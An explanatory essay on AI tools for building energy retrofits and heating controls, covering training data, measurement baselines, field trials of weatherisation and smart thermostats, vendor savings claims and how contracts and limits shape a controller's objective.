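AI tools that recommend retrofits learn from examples that pair a home's description with a result. The result may be a certificate rating, the output of a simulation or a change in metered energy use. Consider a solid-walled, gas-heated house of 100 square metres with a rating of 62. Its certificate implies 20,000 kWh of gas a year but the household uses 12,000. The figures below are invented, and the savings are in pounds a year:

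| Measure | Cost | Rating points | Simulated saving | Metered saving in similar homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall insulation | £9,000 | 13 | £540 | £180 |
| Solar panels | £5,500 | 10 | £280 | £280 |
| Loft insulation | £1,000 | 2 | £90 | £60 |

A model trained on certificates learns to reproduce SAP, including its default values for old walls and any habits the assessors share. It needs no new measurements, and Britain has millions of certificates to train it on. If asked to find the cheapest single measure that reaches band C, it would recommend the solar panels, which raise the rating to 72.

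Models trained on simulations or meters usually work with money or energy. A common objective is net present value, which discounts future savings because people value money more if they get it sooner:

Net present value = −cost + Σ saving ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the year. Over 30 years at a 3.5% discount rate, based on the simulated savings, wall insulation is worth about £930, loft insulation £660 and solar panels −£350, so the software recommends wall insulation. Based on the metered savings, wall insulation loses about £5,700 and loft insulation gains £100.

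The three models therefore give different answers for the same house, though each could be accurate about its own training data. Only the last was trained on data that reflects real walls, installers and residents, but it has the least data, all from homes that have had work done. None of the three would recommend a heat pump, although that would cut emissions most, because their objective counts only money. Changing the training data can correct a forecast of savings, but it doesn't add carbon to the objective.

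### Surrogates and language models

A detailed building simulation can take minutes, which is too slow for comparing millions of combinations of insulation, windows and heating. Engineers therefore build a surrogate model by running the simulator on several thousand varied designs and training a neural network to reproduce its results. An optimiser then uses the network's almost instant predictions to search for the design with the highest net present value. A careful team then runs the best few designs through the original simulator.

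That last check finds errors in how the network approximates the simulator, but not errors in how the simulator models the house. If the simulator assumes that a solid wall loses twice as much heat as it really does, a surrogate with a near-perfect test score will still recommend insulating it, based on inflated savings. Picking the retrofit with the highest of many predicted savings makes a shortfall even more likely, because it favours overestimates.

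The economic inputs deserve as much attention as the physics. In the example, raising the discount rate from 3.5% to 7% lowers the simulated value of wall insulation from about +£930 to −£2,300 and switches the recommendation to the loft, even though the house and the neural network are unchanged. If a tool recommends a single package without showing its discount rate and fuel prices, users can't see the assumptions most likely to reverse the advice.

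More recent tools let a homeowner describe a house to a large language model in ordinary words and ask what to do. *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* (2025) tested several such models on 400 American homes, asking for the measure that would cut the most carbon or pay back soonest. At best, a model's recommendation matched the reference answer in 54.5% of cases and was among the five best options in 92.8%. The models did better on carbon than on payback, which depends on local prices and costs. Different models often gave different answers for the same home. Newer models would probably score higher.

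The reference answers are a bigger limitation than the age of the models. No meter can record what every possible retrofit would have done in the same house, so a ranking of all the options has to be calculated. A perfect score would show only that a language model agrees with the calculation. Language models may be most useful for collecting the details of a house, passing them to an energy model tested against meter readings, and explaining the result in words the owner can question.

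### The Michigan experiment

The strongest evidence that calculated savings can mislead comes from a field experiment. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, a US federal scheme that insulates and repairs low-income households' homes for free. In Michigan the work cost around $5,000 a home.

The researchers could not control who got a retrofit, so they randomly chose some of about 30,000 eligible households to encourage, giving them information and a lot of personal help with the paperwork. Only about 6% of the encouraged households had their homes weatherised, compared with under 1% of the others.

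Because chance alone decided which households received encouragement, any average difference in energy use between the groups had to come from the extra retrofits. For example, if encouragement raised participation by 5 percentage points and average energy use was 0.75% lower in the encouraged group, the extra retrofits must have saved an average of about 0.75% ÷ 0.05, or 15%. The method avoids comparing volunteers with people who never applied. Its result applies strictly to households that took part because someone encouraged them, and these may differ from households that apply unprompted.

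The retrofits cut energy use by roughly 10% to 20%. But the engineering model had projected more than three times the actual savings, and the upfront cost was about twice the value of the energy saved. Even with the benefits of lower emissions included, the average return was about −7.8% a year.

The researchers measured indoor temperatures and found no sign that weatherised homes were significantly warmer. This makes it harder to attribute the missing savings to rebound, the extra energy people use when heating becomes cheaper. It also makes it harder to argue that families gained comfort instead of savings, although temperature readings don't measure draughts, safety or repairs.

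The programme's rules may have contributed to the shortfall. Its auditors generally have to show that a measure's projected savings exceed its cost before they can fund it. This tends to favour measures whose savings the model overestimates, so there would be some shortfall even if the model were right on average.

### Finding the shortfall in Illinois

In *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2023) investigated why retrofits under the same federal programme in Illinois saved less energy than projected. They used machine learning to estimate how much energy each home would have used without its retrofit, then subtracted its metered use to estimate the real saving. They compared this estimate with the projection and with records of the work done.

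Errors in the engineering model accounted for up to 41% of the shortfall, mainly because it overestimated the savings from wall insulation. That fits the British finding that old walls lose less heat than the default values imply. Differences in workmanship accounted for another 43%, and rebound for only 6%.

Given the workmanship figure, better physics alone is unlikely to close the gap. A simulator can model an insulated wall perfectly and still overestimate the savings if the installer leaves a third of the cavity empty. Britain's Home Energy Model assumes correct installation, so it would miss this error. The predictions of a model trained on meter readings would reflect the average quality of past work, and the model might identify poor contractors if the records named them. But it would be better to retrain those contractors than to have the software direct money away from the areas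 where they work.

Savings also varied widely between homes, so better targeting could increase the benefits. In *Energy Efficiency Can Deliver for Climate Policy* (2024), Christensen and colleagues trained a model on the savings from earlier retrofits and used it to predict the savings from others. It was more accurate than the engineering model that guided the funding. They calculated that if the programme had funded the homes and measures with the highest predicted returns, benefits to society, including lower emissions, would have risen from $0.93 to $1.23 for each dollar spent.

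That would turn a programme that loses money into one worth having, without any new insulation technology. But this is a calculation from past projects, and it has not yet been tested in a trial where some agencies follow the model and others carry on as before. In a live programme, contractors would learn which kinds of homes the software ranks highly, and some would describe their customers' homes to match. The agencies would also have to decide how often a scheme for poor households should pass over a cold home because the savings predicted from its meter readings are small.

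## Measuring what was saved

Because a meter can't record energy that wasn't used, evaluators have to estimate savings by subtracting metered use from a counterfactual baseline, as the Illinois researchers did. Any error in the baseline produces an equal error in the estimated saving. If a building uses 95 units and would otherwise have used 100, it has saved 5%, but an analyst who sets the baseline at 103 will report almost 8%.

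### Building a baseline

Most baselines come from a regression, which is a formula fitted to past meter readings. For a school's monthly heating it might be:

Baseline = a + b × H + c × D

H is the month's heating degree-days and D is the number of days the school was open. The constant a covers energy use that depends on neither. The analyst fits a, b and c to at least a year of readings from before the change, then enters H and D for each later month.

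Suppose the fit gives a baseline of 3,000 kWh a month, plus 100 kWh per degree-day and 400 kWh per school day. Last January, the school used 51,000 kWh over 400 degree-days and 20 school days. This January, with a new controller, it used 43,000 kWh over 350 degree-days and 18 school days. The baseline for this January is 3,000 + (100 × 350) + (400 × 18) = 45,200 kWh, so the saving is 2,200 kWh, or 5%. Comparing the two Januaries directly would give 16%, because it would also count the drop in use from having fewer degree-days and school days.

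Analysts usually judge a baseline model by two statistics. One measures the typical size of its errors:

CV(RMSE) = √(Σ (actual − predicted)² ÷ (n − p)) ÷ average use

n is the number of readings and p is the number of fitted constants. The other measure, the normalised mean bias error, leaves out the squaring and the root, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes widely used limits in its Guideline 14. A building simulation calibrated with monthly readings should have a typical error of at most 15% and a bias of at most 5%.

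Those limits are loose for detecting a 5% saving. If monthly errors of 15% are unrelated, the error in a year's total is 15% ÷ √12, or about 4.3%. A measured saving of 5% then has a 95% confidence interval from −3.5% to 13.5%. Errors often persist from month to month, which widens the interval, and more data doesn't reduce bias. The analyst has to check for bias in months left out of the regression, because the fitting method makes the average error zero in the months it uses.

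The main international standard is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), which the Efficiency Valuation Organization maintains. It gives evaluators four options: measuring one key quantity at the equipment and estimating the rest, measuring all the energy the equipment uses, using the whole building's meter, or calibrating a simulation. Measuring only the equipment gives a clearer signal, but it would miss energy used elsewhere, such as by a fan heater that a cold tenant plugs in. For the whole-building option, the protocol has advised that savings should normally exceed 10% of baseline use if the evaluation lasts less than two years, and many AI controllers would save less than that.

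### How a baseline can create savings

An evaluator can report a saving where there was none by choosing a favourable baseline year. Suppose a building's energy use varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5%, and its new controller has no effect. If the evaluator uses the highest of the three previous years as the baseline, the reported saving will average about 4%. A more familiar example is comparing an office's energy use in 2021 with its use in 2019, which credits the software with energy saved because people stayed at home during the pandemic.

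Excluding buildings can also make a useless controller appear to save energy. Suppose 100 buildings get the controller, and the changes in their energy use average zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The evaluator looks into the 25 buildings where use rose most, finds something unusual in each, such as a broken boiler or a new tenant, and drops them. The other 75 show an average saving of about 4%. Each exclusion may have had a good reason, but the evaluator didn't look for similar reasons to exclude buildings where use fell.

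Fixing the baseline period, the adjustments and the grounds for exclusion before anyone sees the results stops people from choosing among several baselines according to the results they give. The IPMVP calls for a written plan of this kind, though such a plan can't prevent an honest but poor choice of baseline.

### Comparing designs

A regression can adjust only for things the analyst recorded. The alternative is to estimate what would have happened without the controller from a comparison, such as with other buildings or with the same building when the controller is switched off.

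| Design | Rules out | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, adjusted for weather | Mild winters and other recorded changes | Price rises, other work on the building, recovery from an unusually bad year |
| Matched comparison | Changes that affect both groups equally | Differences between owners who chose the controller and owners who didn't |
| Randomised trial | Systematic differences between the groups | Bad luck in a small trial, different results among people who would not volunteer |
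| Switching on and off | Lasting differences between buildings | Effects that carry over from one period to the next, slow changes |

A common problem in before-and-after studies is that owners tend to buy a controller after an unusually high bill, and the next bill would probably have been lower anyway. Comparing them with a matched group whose bills were equally high would reveal this. But the groups may still differ in other ways, since a school with a keen energy manager may be more likely both to buy the controller and to turn off the lights.

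Switching between new control software and the old rules works well because an operator can easily turn the software on and off. In the DeepMind cooling trial, the two took alternate days. The method is useless for wall insulation, which can't be turned off. It can also mislead when a building stores heat. Suppose the software needs 95 units of energy a day and the old rules need 100, a saving of 5%. If the software lets the rooms cool slightly towards midnight, the old rules must use 3 units to warm them up again the next day. The meter then shows 92 and 103, an apparent saving of almost 11%. Switching weekly reduces this error, since only one day in seven follows a changeover, but it leaves fewer periods to compare. Choosing the order at random stops the software from always running in, say, the weeks with a Monday holiday.

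### How many buildings a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of buildings in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of energy use between buildings and d is the saving to detect. If s is 15% and d is 5%, n = 2 × 7.84 × 9, or about 140 buildings in each group. Detecting a 10% saving would take about 35 buildings in each group, and detecting a 2.5% saving would take about 560.

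Adjusting for earlier meter readings can greatly reduce the number of buildings a trial needs. If a building's use this year has a correlation of 0.9 with its use last year, adjusting for last year removes 81% of the variance and cuts the number needed in each group from about 140 to 27. Incomplete uptake increases the number needed. If only 73% of the buildings offered a controller install it, the average saving in that group falls to 3.65%, and the trial needs about 265 buildings in each group without that adjustment.

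A switching trial needs only one building. If the building's daily energy use varies by 10% after adjusting for weather, detecting a 5% saving takes about 63 days with the controller and 63 without, assuming the days are independent. The trial would last about four months, and its result would apply only to that building in that season.

### The smart thermostat trials

Some of the best randomised evidence on smart controls comes from homes. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two trials in California with 1,385 households in total. Recruiters approached people at shopping centres, markets and festivals between July 2012 and February 2013. To qualify, people had to own a home with central air conditioning and have a smartphone and fast internet. Half the households were offered a free smart thermostat with professional installation,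 and the others kept their existing thermostats.

The device let people set a weekly schedule and change the temperature from a phone. It learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled, and showed people how their settings compared with those of similar households. Over 18 months, smart meters supplied more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings.

Only 73% of the households offered a thermostat ended up with one, because some declined and some had unsuitable equipment. As in the Michigan experiment, the researchers therefore compared everyone who had been offered one with everyone who hadn't, and scaled up the difference. They also compared changes over time, because the Northern California households offered a thermostat had used 5.5% less electricity beforehand. These are the results from their most detailed model, with 95% confidence intervals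 calculated from the published standard errors:

| | Electricity | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Northern California | −1.3% (−9.4 to +6.9) | +4.7% (−4.2 to +13.7) |
| Central California | +0.3% (−3.9 to +4.4) | +0.2% (−4.2 to +4.5) |
| Both trials | −0.1% (−3.9 to +3.7) | +1.7% (−2.2 to +5.6) |
| Engineers' prediction | −1.3% | −4.0% |

The thermostats had no detectable effect on gas or electricity use. The predictions in the last row come from technical manuals that California's utilities use to justify subsidies. The combined gas result is clearly incompatible with a 4% saving. The electricity result is compatible with a 1.3% saving, although Brandon and colleagues say their most detailed model rejects it. With a standard error of 1.9%, the trials could reliably detect only electricity savings above about 5.4%. Detecting a 1.3% saving would have required around 24,000 households.

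Manufacturers advertised much larger savings. Nest claimed 10% to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling, and ecobee claimed up to 23% on both. These percentages apply only to heating and cooling energy, so the savings are a smaller share of the whole bill. ecobee also used a home held at one constant temperature as its baseline, so anyone who already turned the heating down at night would save less.

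### What people did with the thermostats

The researchers also had a log of almost four million events from 372 of the thermostats, mostly in Northern California. Nearly everyone set a schedule, usually on the day of installation, and the typical schedule was close to the US Department of Energy's advice. But households overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average. Most overrides made the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer, which used more energy.

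Brandon and colleagues argue that the engineers' predictions failed because the simulations assume people leave an efficient schedule alone, while the phone app made it easy to change the temperature. As evidence, they show that households that programmed more settings than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the tenth that programmed the most used 19% less.

This evidence is weaker than the trial itself, as the researchers acknowledge, because people chose how to use the device. People who programme many settings may be careful with energy anyway. Households with no log used about 12% more gas than the control group, but many of them never had the thermostat installed, so the device can't explain the whole difference. The override figures also only partly fit the theory. Households that overrode less than the median used about as much gas as those that overrode more.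 Only the tenth that overrode most stood out, using 32% more gas than the control group. Overrides probably cancelled some of the savings, but the trials don't show how much.

### Replies and contrary results

Other trials have found savings. Brandon and colleagues consider two sets of evaluations the best, one by Broaddus, Ryan and Marrin for the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (2016 and 2018) and the other by Park and colleagues (2017). Both dealt with self-selection by counting everyone whom the programme had encouraged to install a thermostat, and they estimated savings of roughly 1% to 6%. The electricity findings conflict less than the headline results suggest, since a saving of 1% to 3% would fit both sets of results. The gas findings are harder to reconcile.

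The results may not apply to newer thermostats, since the one tested dates from 2012. Some later models use the location of people's phones to turn the heating down when everyone is out, which depends less on occupants trying to save energy. The researchers also knew nothing about the old thermostats. If many of the control homes already had a programmable model, the trials measured the benefit of a better thermostat rather than the benefit of automatic control.

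Automation may be more useful for moving demand than for reducing it. On the 18 days when the utility asked customers to save electricity, homes with the thermostat used 4.0% less than the control group. This result may be due to chance, because the researchers tested so many subgroups that one or two would look significant anyway, and hourly alerts from the state's grid operator had no such effect. Blonz and colleagues' *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (2021) studied a feature that changes the temperature automatically when electricity prices change. A programme like this can shift demand as intended and still save no energy over the year. Brandon and colleagues cite the paper among studies suggesting that smart devices are more beneficial when combined with time-varying prices.

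### Schneider Electric's 22%

Schneider Electric (2026) said that AI can cut a building's energy use by "up to 22%". The company sells building management systems, so it gains if owners believe the figure.

The 22% is a comparison with traditional controls. Most such buildings would first need a smart building management system, which saves energy without AI. The AI layer on top contributes 7.2% to 12.7%. prim.hu's *Az MI lefaraghatja az épületek energiafogyasztásának ötödét* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says explicitly that this range is relative to smart controls. If the 22% and the 12.7% describe the same building, the arithmetic is:

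(1 − x) × (1 − 0.127) = 1 − 0.22

This gives x = 10.7%, so ordinary smart controls would account for almost half of the total. This result also fits the company's statement that AI can more than double the savings from smart controls alone. So an owner who already has a modern system should compare the price of the AI with a saving of at most 7% to 13%.

Schneider Electric calculated all these percentages with building energy models of various scenarios in Australia, India and the United States, not by measuring the difference between buildings with and without the AI. It says it validated the models against pilot deployments. In the IPMVP's terms, this is closest to calibrated simulation. The announcement doesn't give the number of pilots, how long they ran, what the company compared them with or how closely the models matched the pilots' results.

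Simulation is a reasonable way to explore climates and building types that no pilot covered. Some errors cancel out because the same model calculates energy use with and without the AI, but errors in the model's assumptions about how people behave would not. If the staff of a real building override the software whenever someone complains, the model will overestimate the saving, as the thermostat simulations seem to have done.

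### Stockholm's schools

The company has better evidence from Sweden. In *AI-Powered HVAC in Educational Buildings*, Paccou and Roussilhe (2024) examined 87 properties run by SISAB, the municipal landlord of Stockholm's schools. Paccou is a research director at Schneider Electric, and Roussilhe is an independent researcher. Myrspoven's software adjusted temperatures and air flows every 15 minutes, using a separate model for each property, retrained daily.

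Between 2019 and 2023, the properties' use of district heat fell by 3.12% and their use of electricity by 8.93%. Combined use fell by 5,915 MWh, or 5.1%. The same study mentions reductions of up to 25%, about five times the average, in buildings that use Myrspoven's software.

These are meter readings from real buildings over several years, which is much stronger evidence than most commercial claims have. But the study compares energy use before and after the AI was introduced, and the researchers assumed that without it, SISAB would have taken no further steps to save energy. They acknowledge that SISAB's existing audits and adjustments would have saved some, but they couldn't estimate how much, so they counted those savings as part of the AI's effect. Correcting for weather would not remove the effects of the pandemic or the 2022 jump in European energy prices, either of which could have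 changed how schools ran their buildings.

They also left out 33 of the 120 properties, some because data were missing and others because energy-saving projects there would have made the AI's effect hard to isolate. Excluding the second group was sensible, since including it could have made the AI look better than it was. But a comparison with SISAB's other schools would have been more convincing. The company runs over 600 facilities, so it could have chosen at random which ones got the software first.

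### Larger claims and independent tests

Other suppliers report savings several times larger. Lintott, chief executive of ecosync, reports in *Smart Heating* that the company's radiator controls cut heating energy use by an average of 44% in hotels, 43% in schools and heritage buildings, 36% in universities and 33% in public buildings. Large savings are plausible in a hotel that used to heat empty rooms all day, but he states no baseline, period or comparison group, so readers cannot tell how much of the 44% comes from the controls.

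Trane Technologies' *AI and Energy Management* reports that software from BrainBox AI cut heating and cooling energy by 42.7% in four months at Meera Tower, a 52-storey residential building in Dubai. Dubai's summers are far hotter than its winters, so a four-month result depends heavily on which months it is compared with. Results from one tower also can't show what a typical building would save, particularly if the supplier chose which building to publicise.

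Independent tests from 2025 found smaller savings. Khabbazi and colleagues found that commercial buildings saved an average of 13% of heating and cooling costs. According to Paccou and Roussilhe, heating, ventilation and air conditioning use 35% to 65% of a building's energy. If energy use falls in proportion to cost, a 13% cut in these systems saves 4.6% to 8.5% of the building's total energy. The Stockholm result and the low end of Schneider Electric's range for the AI layer both fall between these figures. To save 12.7% of the total in a building where these systems use half the energy, the AI would have to cut their use by about a quarter.

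The Berkeley test found a larger saving on mild days, but it covered only one room. A bigger test is under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where researchers and facilities staff are working with the supplier, Schneider Electric. The MIT Office of Sustainability says the focus will shift from pilots to wider use and to analysing long-term energy and carbon impacts. Because the supplier's staff are part of the team, it will matter whether the university fixes the baseline in advance.

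### Rebound

Analysts usually express rebound as a share of the expected saving. If a controller would save 1,000 kWh but the household turns the heating up and uses 200 kWh of that, the rebound is 20% and the metered saving is 800 kWh. Savings measured in a whole-building trial already reflect rebound, so subtracting it would count it twice. In Illinois, rebound explained little of the shortfall.

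Spending the money saved can cause emissions elsewhere that the buildings' meters don't record. Paccou and Roussilhe list the reinvestment of savings among the possible indirect effects in Stockholm. SISAB spends about €29.4 million a year on 250 GWh, or almost 12 cents per kWh, so saving 5,915 MWh frees up around €700,000 a year. If each euro spent on other things caused 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide, an invented but plausible figure, the spending would add 140 tonnes a year. The study estimates that the energy saved avoids only 259 tonnes, because Stockholm's heat and electricity are already low in carbon. On a dirtier grid, the same spending would offset a much smaller part of the saving. Paccou and Roussilhe estimate that the same system in Boston would avoid about seven times as much carbon.

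### The AI's own footprint

Running the software uses electricity too, and manufacturing servers and sensors causes emissions. Schneider Electric says the carbon avoided in its modelled buildings is more than 100 times the AI's footprint. The Stockholm study puts the ratio at over 60, based on a saving of 64.8 tonnes a year. This implies a footprint of about one tonne a year for the whole system.

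The estimate of one tonne is probably too low. Paccou and Roussilhe had no suitable data for the graphics processors that calculate the settings, so they treated them as ordinary processors, and they warn that this probably understates the result. They also count 1,920 calculations a day, but one every 15 minutes for each of 100 properties would be 9,600.

As a rough check, 9,600 calculations a day at their figure of 100 seconds each take 267 machine-hours. If each machine draws 200 watts, including cooling, that comes to about 19 MWh a year, or a third of 1% of the energy the schools saved. At 0.25 kg per kWh, this electricity adds about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which reduces the ratio from 60 to about 11.

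Another possible error understates the AI's saving. The study divides 259 tonnes by four to get the yearly saving of 64.8 tonnes. But the 259 tonnes come from the difference between energy use in 2019 and in 2023, so they look like the saving for a single year. If so, the ratio would be over 40 even with the extra computing.

Equipment may matter more than electricity. The AI sends new settings so often that it strains the memory of some older controllers and shortens their lives. According to the study, making and running all of these controllers causes about 51 tonnes of emissions over ten years. If they lasted only five years, the extra replacements could add as much as 5 tonnes a year, which would equal the emissions from the computing.

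All of these corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the saving. If better meters, price rises or careful caretakers explained most of the 5.1%, the ratio would fall sharply however much energy the servers used. The baseline is therefore the most important number for a buyer to check.

### Whether savings last

A controller can save much less energy in its fifth winter than in its first, because sensors drift, tenants change, and staff override settings by hand after complaints and forget to undo them. Schneider Electric's *Using AI to Optimize HVAC Systems in Buildings* reports that an AI system in 624 school buildings cut heating energy by 4% and electricity by 15% over about five winter months. The number of buildings suggests that these were also SISAB's schools. The later study found a smaller reduction in electricity use, 8.93%. The two studies cover different buildings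 and seasons, so the difference doesn't prove that the savings faded, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate a five-month result to ten years.

Baselines also become less accurate over time. A regression fitted to 2019 data can't account for a computer room that a school added in 2022, and each such change makes the estimated saving less reliable. This problem is hard to solve for retrofits, though an evaluator can keep comparing the retrofitted buildings with similar ones that had no work done.

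For software, the operator can refresh the baseline by switching the controller off for a few randomly chosen weeks each year. If a building spends £100,000 a year on energy and the controller saves 5%, switching it off for five weeks costs about £480 in lost savings. Five weeks a year give only a rough estimate at first, but after several years the owner would know whether the controller still saves anything.

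## Contracts, safeguards and revision of the objective

An owner who learns that a controller saves nothing can cancel the contract, but the building's tenants or pupils can't because they never signed it. A supplier has to satisfy the customer who pays, so it builds the objective around something that customer wants and can check, usually the bill. The objective includes the occupants' comfort only if the customer cares about it or a law requires it.

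### Why strong rewards can backfire

Economists study this as a problem of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a customer who hires someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. The customer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result. If effort on one task leaves less for the others, a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. A factory that pays by the piece may get more goods, but the goods may be of lower quality and the machines badly maintained.

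Suppose an engineer spends ten hours a month on a school's heating and ventilation. Spending h hours on saving energy is worth £100 × √h to the school, and h hours on keeping the air fresh are worth the same. Five hours on each are worth £447 in total. A bonus for metered savings persuades the engineer to work twelve hours, all on energy, and the value falls to £346. The engineer would have to work twenty hours on energy alone to match the original £447. The school does better with a flat fee, as long as the engineer still works the ten hours without a bonus.

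In general, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the bonus on a measured task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract has no bonus, even when one task can be measured well. They also show that a customer can restrict what the worker does instead of rewarding it, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else.

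The model describes people with limited attention, a constraint that software doesn't have. But fresh air and warmth compete for energy whether a person or software runs the building, and the supplier's engineers still choose what to build and test.

### Landlords, savings shares and ranked lists

Insulation that costs £3,000 and saves £180 a year pays for itself in about 17 years if the owner pays the gas bill. A landlord whose tenant pays the bill gets back only what the insulation adds to the rent, a problem economists call a split incentive. If the insulation adds £60 a year to the rent, the payback takes 50 years, and software that maximises the landlord's return will not recommend the work.

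When the rent includes heating, the problem reverses. The landlord keeps all the savings from a colder building, and the tenants have no financial reason to turn a radiator down. The housing association with forty flats is in this position because it pays for the heat pump's electricity.

Some suppliers take a share of the savings instead of a fee:

Payment = share × (baseline cost − metered cost)

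A shared-savings contract removes much of the buyer's risk, because the supplier earns nothing if its controller saves nothing. But the supplier can raise its payment in three ways, and only one is a real improvement. For example, if a school spends £60,000 a year on heating and the supplier's share is 40%, a true saving of 5% is worth £3,000, of which the supplier gets £1,200. If the baseline is set 3% too high, the reported saving rises to £4,800 and the payment to £1,920, so the school keeps only £1,080 of the real £3,000. If keeping the classrooms a degree cooler cuts the bill by another £3,600, the supplier earns £1,440 more. The school saves money too, so only the people in the classrooms have a reason to object.

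Contract length also matters. A supplier with a five-year contract has little reason to worry that frequent changes of setting will shorten the life of a heat pump meant to last fifteen years. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a worker who owns the equipment's future returns will look after it, but may use it too cautiously.

A ranked list of improvements can leave people out in a less obvious way. Climate Control News' *AI platform gets physical* (2026) describes a subscription product from R-Zero that finds faults in commercial buildings and ranks them by financial impact. It gives the potential saving and repair cost for each fault, which is more useful than hundreds of unsorted alarms. But suppose one fault heats an empty hall at weekends and wastes £3,000 a year, while another keeps a classroom's fresh-air damper shut. Repairing the damper would add £200 a year to the heating bill,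 so a purely financial ranking would put that repair last.

R-Zero's product may well handle the damper better than this. The company says its recommendations draw on industry standards, including one for ventilation, and that its platform maintains air quality while cutting unnecessary outside air. The article reports no measured savings.

### The case for commercial objectives

Few owners would buy these tools if they didn't lower bills. A mediocre objective used in a thousand buildings would save more than an excellent carbon objective that a council wrote for software nobody installs. Money is also a practical measure because invoices are hard to dispute.

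Cost and carbon emissions also often fall together. In a building with a gas boiler and a single gas price, burning 10% less gas cuts both fuel cost and boiler emissions by 10%. The conflicts in earlier sections arise mainly when the software can switch fuels or change when energy is used, or when it saves money in ways that leave occupants worse off.

Kwan (2026), in *Modernizing the built environment*, gives the example of Credit Human, a credit union in San Antonio. Environmental investments made up 4.6% of the cost of its new headquarters and earned a return of 11.45% a year, and the building uses 90% less energy than the two it replaced. The 90% figure compares a new building with old ones, and Schneider Electric, which published the article, sells equipment for such projects. The example shows that a large energy saving can be profitable, but not how often it is.

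The same research, done with Boston University, included interviews with 60 practitioners in Boston and Phoenix. Three quarters of the obstacles they described, such as installers who have never done the work before, are missing from a standard cost-benefit model. A tool that ranks projects by modelled return would miss most of these obstacles, though a count doesn't show how much each one matters.

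Governments can also change a commercial objective by raising fines, without changing the software. A Massachusetts engineer told the researchers that it would be "cheaper to pay the fines" than to upgrade buildings. If an upgrade costs £20,000 a year and the fine is £12,000, software that minimises cost will recommend paying the fine. If the fine rises to £25,000, it will recommend the upgrade.

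### Hard limits on comfort and air quality

A contract can still give the supplier a strong incentive to save energy if it sets hard limits on how cold and stuffy rooms can get, because these limits rule out the most harmful ways of saving it. The DeepMind cooling trials saved energy under dozens of hard limits.

The choice of which quantity to limit matters as much as the value of the limit. Kwan describes a laboratory at a New York medical college where early tests showed that some of the boxes regulating each room's airflow had been programmed to zero, which left the ventilation unsafe. A minimum for the measured airflow in each room would have exposed this fault, but a rule that the ventilation system must be switched on would not.

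Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that limits only move the difficulty, since someone must now specify the limits correctly instead of the reward. That is true, but specifying limits is often easier. Staff can more readily discuss whether a classroom should ever fall below 19°C than put a price on each degree. The owner should still choose a limit that people could tolerate all winter, because a controller that saves money by running near the limit will stay there.

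### Several measures at once

A contract can require energy, carbon, bills, temperature and air quality to be reported side by side, so that a gain on one measure at the expense of another is visible. Fawcett and Topouzi found that none of the regulations, standards and assessment tools they compared relied on a single energy-related measure. The Passivhaus standard, for example, also requires an airtightness test and a check for overheating. This shows that specialists find several measures useful, but not that buildings assessed with them perform better.

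The main objection to a list of measures is that it doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. If energy use falls by 6% and complaints rise by 20%, the supplier will advertise the first figure. A longer list also gives the supplier more chances to find a favourable number, so the contract should specify in advance which bad results would override success on the other measures.

### An audit measure outside the objective

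The owner can keep one or more measures out of both the software's objective and the supplier's pay. A school might send someone with a handheld meter to a few classrooms chosen at random, or count the portable heaters that staff have brought in. Neither the software nor the supplier is rewarded for improving these figures, so the figures are more likely to keep reflecting whether the goal is being met.

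Comparisons of this kind exposed both the hospital algorithm's bias and the sensor mismatch in the cooling trials.

An audit finds harm only after it has happened, so it can't replace limits. Attaching large penalties to an audit also gives the supplier a reason to game it. A supplier who knows the date of an inspection can raise the ventilation that morning. Choosing dates and rooms at random makes this harder, and so does paying the inspector a flat fee. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate tasks by how easy they are to measure.

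### Payment for metered results

A contract that pays for a better energy rating partly rewards chance variation between assessments. Fawcett and Topouzi cite an analysis of repeated assessments of 1.6 million homes in England and Wales, which predicted that 15% of homes rated D could reach C by chance. Basing payment on metered energy use avoids this problem and makes the installer responsible for faults that are left out of a model.

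The best-known example in housing is Energiesprong (Dutch for "energy leap"), which began with a pilot in the Netherlands in 2013. Its installers use factory-made parts and aim to finish a whole house in under a week. The contract guarantees that the house will produce as much energy as it uses each year for 30 years. Savings on energy and maintenance pay for the work. An installer who expects to be responsible for those costs for decades has a good reason to seal the joints properly.

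By 2020 the programme had completed 5,000 homes in the Netherlands. It made airtightness tests standard after problems with early projects. A test can find a leaky wall while the builders are still on site, whereas a meter might take a winter to reveal it. Fawcett and Topouzi's case study describes how the guarantee works but gives no metered results, so it can't show that guaranteed homes outperform others.

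The finances are also tight. Social landlords were expected to be able to fund the work themselves once the price fell to £50,000 a home, which is £1,667 a year over 30 years without interest. The example house in earlier sections spent £720 a year on gas, so saving all of it would cover less than half the annual cost. A yearly balance of zero also doesn't mean zero emissions, for the same reason that annual matching of certificates doesn't.

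The strongest objection to payment by results is that the installer can't control the weather or the residents. It will charge for taking on that risk, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the charge is:

Risk charge = ½ × a × s² × σ²

Here a is the supplier's dislike of risk, s is the share of the result it bears, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the result for reasons outside its control. Suppose a school's metered saving has a standard deviation of £3,000 a year for such reasons and a is 0.0002. A supplier that bears the whole result would charge £900 for the risk, but one that bears 40% would charge £144. Adjusting the payment for weather and occupancy reduces σ, but gives the two sides more to disagree about.

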